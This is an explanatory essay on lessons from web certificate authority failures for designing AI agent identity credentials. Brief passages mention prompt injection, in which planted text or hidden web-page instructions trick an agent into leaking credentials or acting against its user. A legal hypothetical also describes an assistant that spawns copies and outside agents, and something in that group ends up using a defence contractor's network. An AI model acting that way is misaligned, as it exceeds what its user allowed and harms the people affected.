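# Lessons from certificate authority failures for AI agent identity

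## How web certificates work and what agent identity systems borrow from them

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks who controls a website and then signs a certificate stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site's name. Browsers depend on these certificates for nearly every page they load. Since 2011, attackers have broken into authorities, authorities have signed certificates for people with no right to them, and browser makers have stopped trusting several authorities altogether. Governments, standards bodies and companies are now designing similar systems to identify AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, often for someone who is not watching. Many of these designs reuse parts of the web's certificate system, so its history is some of the best evidence of how the new systems might fail.

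### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair is two linked numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a short string, the digital signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if someone made the signature with a different private key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a signature that passes the check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

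A public key does not show who holds the matching private key. Anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank. Certificates exist to close this gap. *Problems with the Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) for the World Wide Web* (Housley and O'Donoghue, 2016) lists the main contents of a certificate: a subject name, a public key, a limited lifetime and the signature of the certificate authority. Before signing, the authority should check that the name belongs to the applicant and that the applicant holds the private key. It usually checks the key by sending a challenge that only the holder can answer. For an ordinary website, the name is a domain name, so the authority should check that the applicant controls that domain.

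### One connection, step by step

Suppose someone types shop.example into a browser.

1. The browser contacts the site, and the site sends its certificate along with an intermediate certificate. The intermediate belongs to the authority that signed the site's certificate, and it contains that authority's public key.
2. The browser uses this public key to test the signature on the site's certificate.
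3. The browser then moves one level up and tests the signature on the intermediate, this time with the public key of a root. There is nothing above the root to test. The browser accepts it because the maker of the browser or the operating system put it in a built-in list, the trust store.
4. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the user typed, and today's date with the certificate's start and end dates. If either is wrong, the user gets a warning page.
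5. The site uses its private key to sign some data that is unique to this connection, and the browser tests the result with the public key from the certificate.

The last step matters because certificates are public. An impostor can copy the certificate of shop.example and send it to visitors, but cannot produce the fresh signature without the private key. Once all the tests pass, the two sides agree on encryption keys and the page loads. Browsers may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and Chrome and Safari reject certificates without proof of an entry in a public log.

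These steps establish only that the browser is connected to whoever controls the name shop.example. A fraudster who registers sh0p.example can get a valid certificate for that name, and every step above will succeed.

### The four parties and the Forum

In this example, the website is the subject, and the certificate authority signs its certificate. The browser, acting for its user, is the relying party because it checks the certificate and acts on the result. A root program decides which authorities go into the trust store. Google (for Chrome), Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program.

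These parties' interests are poorly aligned because the site chooses the authority, but the visitor, who has usually never heard of it, bears the loss if it was careless. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, describes the trust involved as a belief that root authorities have properly verified that each applicant acts for the domain's owner.

Common rules partly justify that belief. They come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers organised in 2005 (CA/Browser Forum, 2013). The group began with guidelines for a premium type of certificate. It did not announce the Baseline Requirements, the first industry-wide standard for issuing and managing website certificates, until December 2011 (CA/Browser Forum, 2011). According to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, an authority must confirm that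 the applicant has registered or controls the domain name. If the certificate also names a company, the authority must verify the company's name and address with a reliable source such as a government agency. For a private individual, it inspects a photo ID.

The Forum is voluntary and cannot make anyone obey its rules, but the root programs can remove an authority that breaks them. As the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, the Forum writes the rules and the browsers enforce them. The Chrome Root Program requires participating authorities to follow the latest Baseline Requirements, and in *moving forward together* it reserves the option of adding rules that appear only in its own policy. One of the Forum's rules sets the maximum lifetime of a certificate, which has fallen from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026. It will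 drop to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029.

The Baseline Requirements do not cover certificate authorities that companies run only for internal use and whose root certificates browsers do not ship. This exemption matters for agents because much current work on agent credentials assumes a private system of this kind.

### Any authority can vouch for any name

By default, every authority in the web's trust store can issue a valid certificate for any domain name. Even if a bank chooses its authority carefully, a browser will accept a certificate for the bank's name from any other authority in the store. Each name is therefore only as safe as the weakest authority, as Gmail users in Iran learned in 2011 after attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Housley and O'Donoghue noted that many intermediate certificates also pass on the full powers of the authority above them, sometimes to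 organisations that do not face the same audits.

Engineers wrote remedies for this problem into the standards. One is the name constraint, a field in an intermediate certificate that restricts its holder to certain domains. Authorities rarely used it. In 2016 one major browser still did not support it, so authorities were reluctant to rely on it, and those that did include the field marked it as something a browser could ignore. The large authorities also had a commercial reason to leave it out, because they sell certificates under every top-level domain and could not limit themselves to a short list of names.

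The other remedy lets a domain's owner publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for it. According to Zeltser, authorities have had to check these records since 2017. A careful authority will refuse a request that conflicts with the record. But because the authority does the checking, an attacker who controls it can skip this step without the browser detecting it.

Both remedies came after the system was already in use. A limit on issuers has no effect until relying parties enforce it, which on the web meant waiting for every major browser. Designers of agent credentials can still build such limits into the first version of the credential check.

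### What an agent is, and why services want to identify one

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, that goes back and forth between a large language model and a set of tools. The program sends the model context, such as the user's request, and the model's reply determines which tool to use. The program calls the tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats until the task is finished. The program holds the credentials. The document, a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, forbids giving the model any access to credentials, because an attacker could plant text that tricks the model into revealing them.

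Most organisations do not yet give agents their own identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for those that do. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. A service cannot distinguish between agents that share a key, or between an agent and the person whose credentials it uses.

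In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives several reasons why a service might care about an agent's identity. If an agent books a trip and exceeds the budget, someone has to work out who pays. Services need to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones and manage their resources, and they may want to offer agents a more efficient interface. Some also worry that agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements will undercut their business. These purposes call for different information, and Flanagan points out that some may not require identifying the agent.

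Lawyers tend to put liability first. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call tying every AI action to a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. Public figures have taken up a similar aim. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, has joined a project meant to show who is behind an agent on the web. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has called for digital IDs for agents and said that the government has no unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

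An agent that carries the same identifier everywhere reduces its user's privacy, because different services can pool what they have seen of its requests. Those requests can reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan imagines someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

### The same connection with an agent as the subject

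Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight for under 400 euros, and the agent connects to an airline's server. As before, the server first presents its certificate, and the agent's software checks it as a browser would.

The airline then needs to verify who is connecting. On the ordinary web, the visitor's browser rarely presents a certificate, and the person logs in with a password instead. An agent can use mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this as one way for agents to authenticate.

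The airline can follow the chain upwards, but agents have no equivalent of the browser's trust store to check the root against. If the agent's operator runs a private authority, the airline won't recognize its root. The public web authorities are withdrawing from client certificates as Chrome's root program restricts its hierarchies to certificates for servers. Ryan Hurst, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, gives 15 June 2026 as the date from which Chrome rejects new certificates that also work for clients, and Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8* adds a second date, 15 March 2027. Hurst agrees with separating the two uses but points out that an agent's operator cannot arrange trust in advance with every service the agent might meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about open networks, finding that the technical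 standards are mature but agents have no widely trusted issuer.

The name check also changes. A browser compares the name in the certificate with the address the user asked for. The airline did not ask for a particular agent, so it has nothing to compare the agent's name with. It can learn the caller's name, for example spiffe://travel.example/booking. Kasselman and colleagues suggest this format, which puts the operator's trust domain first and the program after it. The airline must decide separately whether to do business with that caller.

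Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Large websites also run on many servers, sometimes with the same certificate on all of them, and visitors have no reason to care which one they reach. But copies of an agent receive different instructions from different people and may behave quite differently. If one copy starts making fraudulent bookings and all the copies share a credential, the airline can only block every customer of that operator or block none.

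A website may stay up for decades and renew its certificate every few months, while an agent instance may exist only for the length of one task. Short-lived credentials suit such an agent, and checking their dates works as usual, but tracing responsibility can be difficult once the agent is gone. In a hypothetical from Arbel and colleagues, a household assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and the copies bring in smaller agents from elsewhere. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. The smaller agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved this. Expired credentials can help here only if somebody kept a record of who held them.

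Agents can also create other agents, called subagents. The booking agent might start one to search for seats and another to pay. This is a little like a certificate authority issuing an intermediate certificate, and it carries the same danger that the parent's full powers can pass down the chain. One proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require services to check the whole chain of delegation and would forbid any step from granting more powers than the step before it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying multi-step chains.

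The biggest change is that the booking agent acts for the traveller, whereas a website acts for itself, so the airline needs to know whether the traveller agreed to this purchase. A web-style certificate identifies the agent to the airline but doesn't show what the agent is permitted to do. Hurst says companies already confuse identity with permission when they admit anyone who holds a public certificate. The usual solution is to add a second credential, an access token under OAuth, the standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. In the scheme of Kasselman and colleagues, one field of the token identifies the agent and another identifies the person or system it acts for.

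### The main families of proposals

Designers of agent identity mostly start from tools that already exist, although, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) points out, engineers built each of those tools for some other kind of subject. The proposals fall into five families:

- In workload identity, a company's own infrastructure inspects a program when it starts and issues it a short-lived credential, as systems that follow the SPIFFE standard already do for ordinary software.
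- With delegated access tokens, a person or organisation grants an agent limited permissions, and the agent shows the resulting token to each service; OAuth is the usual base.
- Domain-based names attach an agent to a domain that its operator controls, as in the Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a set of draft specifications that combines domain names, certificates and public logs.
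- Registries hold searchable entries for agents and tools and tie each one to a publisher, an approach that the *ARD Specification* takes.
- With self-issued identifiers, an agent or its operator generates a key pair and an identifier without asking any authority, and others may add signed claims about it; the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents a framework from this tradition.

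The families overlap. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group had adopted by September 2026, combines workload identity with delegated tokens. Its supporters think nearly all the parts needed for agent identity already exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, attributes the problem to an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Otsuka and colleagues disagree and argue that agent identity needs to be designed from first principles.

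The two sides are closer than they sound, because Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate workload identity as ready for production use. Their complaint is mainly about delegation over several steps and accountability across organisations, and the evidence favours them on both points. Workload identity works best where one operator knows in advance which programs will communicate. A draft project plan from the US standards institute NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), likewise begins with agents inside companies and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources. The airline's problem is with those external agents, and it is the problem most like the one certificate authorities took on for websites.

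Anyone who designs or reviews a system for that open setting faces a series of decisions, each of which narrows the next. The first is what the credential contains, because that determines what an issuer has to check. The next are who the issuer is and what it must check about the applicant and the software before signing. Issuers can lose control of their keys, so the designer needs a plan for that before the first credential is issued, as well as public logs or registries where outsiders can spot a credential that should not exist. The remaining decisions are how to revoke a credential, what to do about an agent that misbehaves while its credentials are still valid, and who can remove an issuer that fails.

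## Deciding what an agent credential says

The claim "this is the travel.example booking agent" could refer to a language model, the program built around it, one running copy of that program, the company that runs it, or the person the agent is working for. An issuer has to check each of these differently, and services want them identified for different reasons.

### Five possible subjects

| Subject | In the flight-booking example | What a service can use it for |
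|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses the agent's next step | Audit: finding which past requests came from a model with a known flaw |
| Agent software | The booking program, with its instructions and tools | Access: admitting only programs the service has approved |
| Agent instance | The copy handling this traveller's trip | Rate limits on one copy, and audit of its requests |
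| Operator | The travel company that runs the program | Liability, complaints and limits on total traffic |
| Principal | The traveller | Access to the traveller's own account, and liability for purchases the traveller approved |

The model is probably the least useful of these to an airline. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same model have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but a model card gives no cryptographic proof that the deployed model matches it. One framework in their survey would put a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, so any change to the model would change the hash and invalidate the identity. This would expose a swapped model, but the operator would need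 a new identity document after every update.

Agent software is hard to identify because its behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, also counts five identities in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), but divides them differently. It separates an agent's code from its context, meaning the instructions and settings that shape its behaviour. The other three are the instance, the holder of the credential and the subject on whose behalf the agent acts. Existing identity frameworks cannot record that two agents share a model but have different instructions. There is also no agreement on whether an agent keeps its identity after an update.

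The principal may be more than one person. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. OAuth is designed for a single person to grant access, so it has no rule for combining the twelve people's permissions.

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public what metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that metadata should be fixed or last only for a task. They also asked whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. Whether metadata should be fixed or temporary depends on whether it describes the operator or an instance. An operator usually outlasts its instances, so one credential with one expiry date will suit one of them badly. A short-lived credential for the instance can still contain the operator's permanent name.

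### Agents that log in as their users

According to the OpenID Foundation, the most pressing security threat from agents today is that users give them their own passwords or logged-in sessions. Its members report that assistants at private equity firms search email and documents with a partner's login, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute everything to the human, even a leak caused by a malicious document that tricked the agent. Rate limits and fraud detection also work less well, because they are designed for logins that each belong to one actor with fairly steady habits.

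The Foundation's main recommendation is to give each agent its own credential, linked to the software and to the person or organisation the agent works for, and to record that link in every log entry. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on comments on the concept paper, also calls for agents to have their own identifiers, bound to the user or system operating them. It warns that this will be harder with consumers. A company can control how its own agents log in, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers use. People will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

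Otsuka and colleagues describe "dual-identity credentials", which bind an agent to its human or organisational owner. The delegation can be set up in three ways, each of which produces a chain of accountability that an auditor can trace back to a human. But the word "owner" can be ambiguous. In the booking example, the travel company runs the program and the traveller gives the order. If the agent ignores the 400-euro limit, the company may be at fault, but a traveller who approved the fare and later regrets it has a weaker complaint. A credential with a single owner field cannot distinguish the two cases, so the operator and the principal need separate fields.

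Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify AIs themselves as well as the people behind them. Their "thick" identity would sort AIs into distinct, lasting units with stable goals, and they propose a national register of AI-run corporations for this purpose. An ordinary credential cannot sort AIs this way, because holding a key does not show that an agent's goals are stable.

### What happened when web certificates claimed more

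Most websites use a domain-validated certificate, which certifies only that the applicant controls the domain name. That claim is narrow enough for software to check without human help. Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019) dates to 2007, also tie the domain to a legal entity.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) require the certificate authority to check that the applicant legally exists, has a physical address and is in business. It must also confirm that the applicant controls the domain and that the people who requested and approved the certificate were authorised to do so. For sole proprietorships and partnerships, an owner or officer has to show identity documents in person. These checks can take weeks. In return, browsers used to display the organisation's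 name next to the web address.

The guidelines state that the certificate does not assure users that the named organisation is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. But they list helping to combat phishing, the use of fake sites to steal passwords, among its secondary purposes. A user who sees a familiar company name beside the address is likely to find it reassuring.

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how little reassurance the name could give by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtaining an EV certificate for it from the authority Comodo. The well-known payment processor of that name is a Delaware company. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that the company cost 100 dollars, the certificate cost 77 and the work took less than an hour. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after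 the company was formed. Apple's Safari browser showed the company name in place of the web address, so an attacker would not even need a convincing domain, as Carroll noted in a passage quoted by Willison in *Extended Validation is Broken*.

Every fact in Carroll's certificate was true, but the authorities disagreed about how to handle such cases. Comodo CA (2018) revoked the certificate in March 2018 under its rules against impersonation, then decided that Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone, apologised and offered a replacement. DigiCert (2018) accepted that researchers with companies named after Stripe and Cloudflare had met the EV rules, but turned them away because the better-known firms were its customers and had not given permission. Users read more into the name than the rules covered, so staff at each authority had to decide case by case which truthful names were too confusing.

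Some of the facts were also easy to fake. Certificate authorities relied on Dun & Bradstreet, a business database, for these checks. In *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS*, Carroll (2018) reported persuading Dun & Bradstreet to list one company at an address that did not exist and a second company one street number away from the real Cloudflare. Comodo cancelled both orders before issuing either certificate.

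Most users hardly noticed the display. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid it from 1% of users of Chrome's standard release for two weeks in January 2019 and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of browsers. Users submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to EV pages with the company name showing and on 43.49% without it. They were also about equally willing to let the browser fill in a saved credit card. On one of the 20 most-visited EV sites, people without the display made fewer visits, but the effect was small.

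Thompson and colleagues also tested Carroll's kind of attack in a survey of 1,242 people in the US and UK. Participants saw a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with the wrong country next to the company name. No more than 8% in any group remarked on the country, and the country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt logging in. One participant had never noticed "MX" on a PayPal page before but thought it seemed legitimate.

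Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome moved it into a panel behind the lock icon in version 77 because, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the display did not protect users as intended. In *Intent to Ship*, Thayer (2019) announced a similar change for Firefox and noted that nobody had found a fix for identical company names in the 18 months since Carroll's demonstration.

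Jakob Bohm, a software executive, objected in a reply to Thayer that the browsers were to blame for showing only the company and country, when the state would have distinguished the two Stripes. Peter Gutmann answered that a decade of data had shown no benefit except to the authorities' income. Gutmann has the stronger argument about the display, since few people would read an extra field when they ignored the existing ones. But the certificates also gave customers and police someone to contact if something went wrong. The PKI Consortium (2019), defending them on behalf of the certificate industry, pointed out that Bank of America's contained its Delaware registration number and confirmed its business location in Chicago.

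EV certificates were therefore reasonably good evidence for assigning liability, but browsers displayed them to people who were deciding whether to type in a password. Agent credentials avoid part of this problem because the relying party is usually a program, which can check every field on every connection and compare registration numbers exactly. The program must still be given the expected number, because an airline that admits any agent run by "a verified company" would also admit one run by Carroll's Stripe.

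### Good credentials and bad conduct

However thorough the issuer's checks are, a valid credential and a fresh signature show only that the caller controls a key to which the issuer has attached certain facts. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate "the container" and not "the content". An agent can pass every check and then read a web page whose hidden instructions make it act against its user. It may also misbehave without an attacker, because models sometimes pursue goals their users did not intend.

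The OpenID Foundation suggests adding "trust marks", signed statements that someone has vetted an agent or tool against a recognised security baseline. These could be useful if each named the test, the software version and the date. Without those details, a trust mark would be a general label such as "safe", and services would be tempted to rely on it much as web users were meant to rely on the company name. Even a detailed mark describes the agent only as it was when tested, and a later change to its instructions could make the result worthless.

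### The privacy objection

Each extra fact in a credential also gives services another way to recognise the person behind the agent and combine their records of that person. Flanagan gives the example of a contractor who does not want current clients to know about a search for new work. A service can recognise a caller as an agent without learning who uses it, but the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent may identify the user.

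The usual reply is to disclose only what a transaction needs. Flanagan herself notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Otsuka and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove it holds a valid credential without revealing the data inside. The agent can then show each service only the relevant facts, and two services cannot use the proofs to link its visits. A simpler measure is to give the agent a different identifier for each service.

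This reply is convincing for the credential itself, but the traveller's email address and card number will still link purchases at different shops. Accountability also suffers, because a service that cannot recognise an agent from elsewhere cannot learn from another service's bad experience with it. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to keep a private record of which instance served which person and to give each service a reference number to quote in a dispute. The operator's records would be very revealing, so this works only if people trust the operator more than they trust any service the agent visits.

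### What the airline needs to know

Suppose the booking agent starts one subagent to search for flights and another to pay. During the search, the airline needs little more than a stable reference for the operator so that it can limit the number of requests. When the payment subagent tries to buy a ticket, the airline needs more:

- proof that the subagent holds the private key that matches its credential
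- the name of the operator, so that there is someone to contact or block
- evidence that the authority to buy came from the traveller through the booking agent, and that neither step added powers
- the flight and price that this authority covers, and when it expires
- a reference number that the operator can trace to this instance

The airline does not need to know which model the agent uses or see its instructions, which might mention why the traveller is going. It also does not need an identifier that the agent uses with hotels or the traveller's bank. It should not see the 400-euro limit either, because it would then have a reason to quote 399. The booking agent can choose a fare first and then get a token for that flight at that price. The airline does need the passenger's name and perhaps passport details for the ticket, but these belong in the booking form, not in a credential the agent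 shows to every service.

The list is harder to satisfy if the traveller runs the agent on a home computer. The operator and the principal are then the same person, so naming the operator also names the traveller, even during the search. The airline could instead accept a credential from an issuer that has checked the operator's identity and will reveal it only in a dispute. That would protect the traveller's privacy, but both sides would have to trust the issuer.

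## Choosing who issues agent credentials

When an airline accepts a booking agent's credential, it relies on whoever signed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for relying on an AI system's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the system that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Existing cryptography can handle the first three, but the paper sets aside the question of trust, partly because of the social questions it raises.

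The airline needs someone to vouch that this agent instance belongs to travel.example, and that travel.example is a real company that will answer for its agents. The travel company knows the first fact better than anyone, but its own word is weak evidence for the second. Different issuers can vouch for each fact, and most candidates are suited to only one.

### The operator and the AI developer

An operator can truthfully state which of its agents are running, whom each one serves and what it has allowed each one to do. It can fund a private certificate authority to issue their credentials, so no outside applicant pays for a favourable answer. It can refuse credentials only to its own agents. An attacker who takes over the authority can create fake agents of that operator, but not of other companies, as long as services accept the operator's signature only for its own names. However, a fraudulent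 operator can also issue valid credentials to its agents.

Chan and colleagues propose that deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, assign the IDs. Each ID would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It would link to a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. A deployer starts most of these instances itself, so it can number and link them easily. But the incident database would be safer with someone else, because the deployer would be keeping the record of its own failures. Even routine records go out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes it.

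Some deployers are also AI developers. A developer that hosts an agent can vouch for the model, the software and the account that started it. If another company runs the agent and only sends requests to the developer's model, the developer can't verify the rest of the program. It also can't observe a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. Its customers pay it through subscriptions and usage fees, so it has little reason to vouch for agents built on a competitor's model.

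*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, similarly says that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for anyone else's. People who host their own agents therefore have no comparable issuer. If airlines and shops accepted only the credentials of a few large developers, those people would have to become customers of one of those developers. A fault in one developer's issuing system could also stop the agents of every business that depends on it.

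Google already combines several of these roles on the web. It runs online services, the certificate authority that vouches for them, and one of the root programs that judge certificate authorities. Hardman's *Where Trust Bottoms Out* describes a notice Google sent its cloud customers in May 2026. It advised them to make sure by mid-June that their systems trusted all of Google's root certificates, because many of its services were switching to a different type of key. Google wanted the change for efficiency and it did no obvious harm, but the customers had no say in it.

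### Commercial authorities and payment networks

A commercial certificate authority already checks domains and, for a higher fee, companies, so it could supply the facts the airline lacks about travel.example. But the applicant pays for the check and the visitors it protects do not, so a strict authority loses business to a lax one.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without any checks. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A privacy seal is most valuable to a site that visitors would otherwise avoid, so a certifier that rarely rejects applicants will attract untrustworthy ones.

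Certificate authorities have a somewhat better record because browser makers can ruin them by withdrawing trust. Browsers began doing this in 2017 to Symantec, one of the largest authorities. TRUSTe faced no such threat, since browsers loaded pages with or without its approval. Letting applicants pay issuers is tolerable if someone with different interests can punish careless issuers, but nobody can yet do that for agent credentials.

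*DigiCert supports Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform* (Gibson, 2026) describes DigiCert's "AI Passport", a signed credential that identifies an agent and links it to an accountable owner. Accompanying "visas" set out which systems and data the agent may use, what it may do and for how long. Other organisations can check these credentials without sharing an identity provider with the owner. The owner or the passport's issuer can set policies for revoking the agent's authority. DigiCert already sells the service to organisations that want to manage their own agents, so it would sometimes have to choose between the interests of a paying customer and those of an organisation, such as an airline, that checks the credentials but pays DigiCert nothing.

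Payment networks have different incentives. The merchant pays a fee on each card sale, so the party that relies on the check provides much of the money. The networks' rules also set in advance whether a bank or a merchant bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase, and the cardholder's bank has already checked who the cardholder is. A network could therefore truthfully vouch that a particular agent may charge a particular customer's card up to a certain amount. Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agent payments in 2025. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so that a merchant can recognise it.

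A card network's agent credential is probably the best available evidence at the moment of purchase, but it does not help with an agent that only compares fares or sends email. A network can also shut out people who have broken no law. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks without a court order. If a network's agent credentials failed, a merchant could fall back on another network, but an agent approved only by the failed network would be unable to pay.

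### Governments

Governments create some of the facts that other issuers look up. A state can vouch that a company is on its register or that a person holds its identity card, and taxes or registration fees cover the cost. But a state can also exclude foreigners, people without documents and its political opponents. If it performs badly, nobody can take over its register, and the law may require relying parties to keep accepting the credentials it issues.

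Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, wants digital IDs for agents, which PYMNTS describes as essentially birth certificates. Cossa is worried because security teams had been working to give each user and device as little access as possible, whereas an agent gets everything it needs to work independently. Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in autumn 2026. Despite that description, the government would only be identifying agents within its own agencies, much as any large operator might. A public version would work better for companies than for agents, because states already record when a company is formed, while an operator can start and stop thousands of agent instances in a day.

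Kazakhstan's attempts to intercept web traffic show why browser makers distrust state issuers. The government created a root certificate in 2015, and in July 2019 internet providers began telling customers to install it. On a device that trusted this root, the government could produce a valid-looking certificate for any website, intercept the traffic between the user and the site, and read it before encrypting it again and passing it on. On 21 August, Mozilla and Google made their browsers reject the certificate even if a user had installed it by hand, and Apple announced a similar change to Safari. The government tried again in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked it again.

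Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, national authorities approve and supervise companies that issue "qualified" certificates naming the legal entity behind a website. Browsers gave these certificates no special treatment. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revision of Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise them and display the owner's identity. The text negotiators agreed on in 2023 also prevented browsers from imposing their own mandatory requirements on these certificates.

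Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against it that November. They argued that one member state could approve an issuer that helped it intercept traffic throughout the EU, and that browsers could not remove that issuer. Supporters said people should be able to see whom they were dealing with online, and that this should not depend on the preferences of a few American companies.

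The EU's 2024 regulation still requires browsers to recognise and display qualified certificates, but its preamble leaves browser makers free to decide how to authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. Browser makers with substantiated security concerns may also take precautions against particular certificates. They must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor, who can ask them to stop if an investigation leaves the issuer's approval in place.

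The researchers were right about the danger, since DigiNotar had also issued certificates for the Dutch government before the 2011 break-in. The compromise in the preamble limits that danger fairly well by letting a browser obtain the qualified certificate separately and use it only as a label, while an ordinary certificate secures the connection. A false label might mislead visitors about who owns the site, but it would not let anyone impersonate the domain. Agent systems could make the same separation, so that a government could confirm that travel.example belongs to a registered company without being able to create that company's agents.

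### Let's Encrypt

Until 2015, cost and inconvenience were common reasons for running a website without encryption. Let's Encrypt removed both by issuing free certificates and automating the work, so that a program on the web server requests certificates, proves control of the domain and renews them without human help. The number of websites it serves rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year, according to the annual report of the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs it (ISRG, 2025). Encrypted connections made up 39% of page loads when Let's Encrypt started and now exceed 95% in many parts of the world, though ISRG's executive director, Josh Aas, does not credit Let's Encrypt with the whole increase.

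According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of ssl certificate authorities for websites* (2026), 64.5% of websites used Let's Encrypt on 9 November 2026. GlobalSign was second with 21.1%. Let's Encrypt had a smaller share of new certificates, with 54.5% in the four weeks to 19 June, ahead of Google's authority with 13.5%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026).

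ISRG is a tax-exempt California corporation with about 25 staff. Its ten directors include employees of Cisco, Amazon Web Services, the French hosting company OVHcloud, Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships provided 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%. Most of the rest came from Divvi Up, its service for collecting statistics privately. About half its spending went on Let's Encrypt. ISRG has also announced a million euros of public money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers.

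Let's Encrypt charges no fee, so it loses no revenue when it refuses an applicant. It still has other interests to balance. Large sponsors could withdraw their support, and a Mozilla employee sits on its board even though Mozilla's root program supervises it. As a US organisation, it must also obey American sanctions. But it has many sources of income and every browser maker can inspect its conduct, which makes it hard to do favours in secret.

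Let's Encrypt keeps its costs low by checking only that an applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is. In June 2025 ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, stopped storing the email addresses that some subscribers had provided and deleted the millions it already held. This was good for privacy, but it means an airline with a complaint about travel.example could not expect Let's Encrypt to know whom to contact.

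Let's Encrypt had two mishaps in May 2026 that show what happens when so large an issuer has trouble. On 8 May it briefly stopped issuing certificates. Two of its intermediate certificates, created in September 2025, lacked a field that the root programs' shared rules had required since June 2025, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Sites that already had certificates could keep using them during the pause.

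On 31 May, some visitors had trouble connecting to sites that use Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for their owners, because of how Let's Encrypt certificates had been bundled. Cloudflare's *Issues with TLS certificates using Lets Encrypt CA* (2026) advised customers to switch to another certificate authority, and the company fixed the problem in under six hours.

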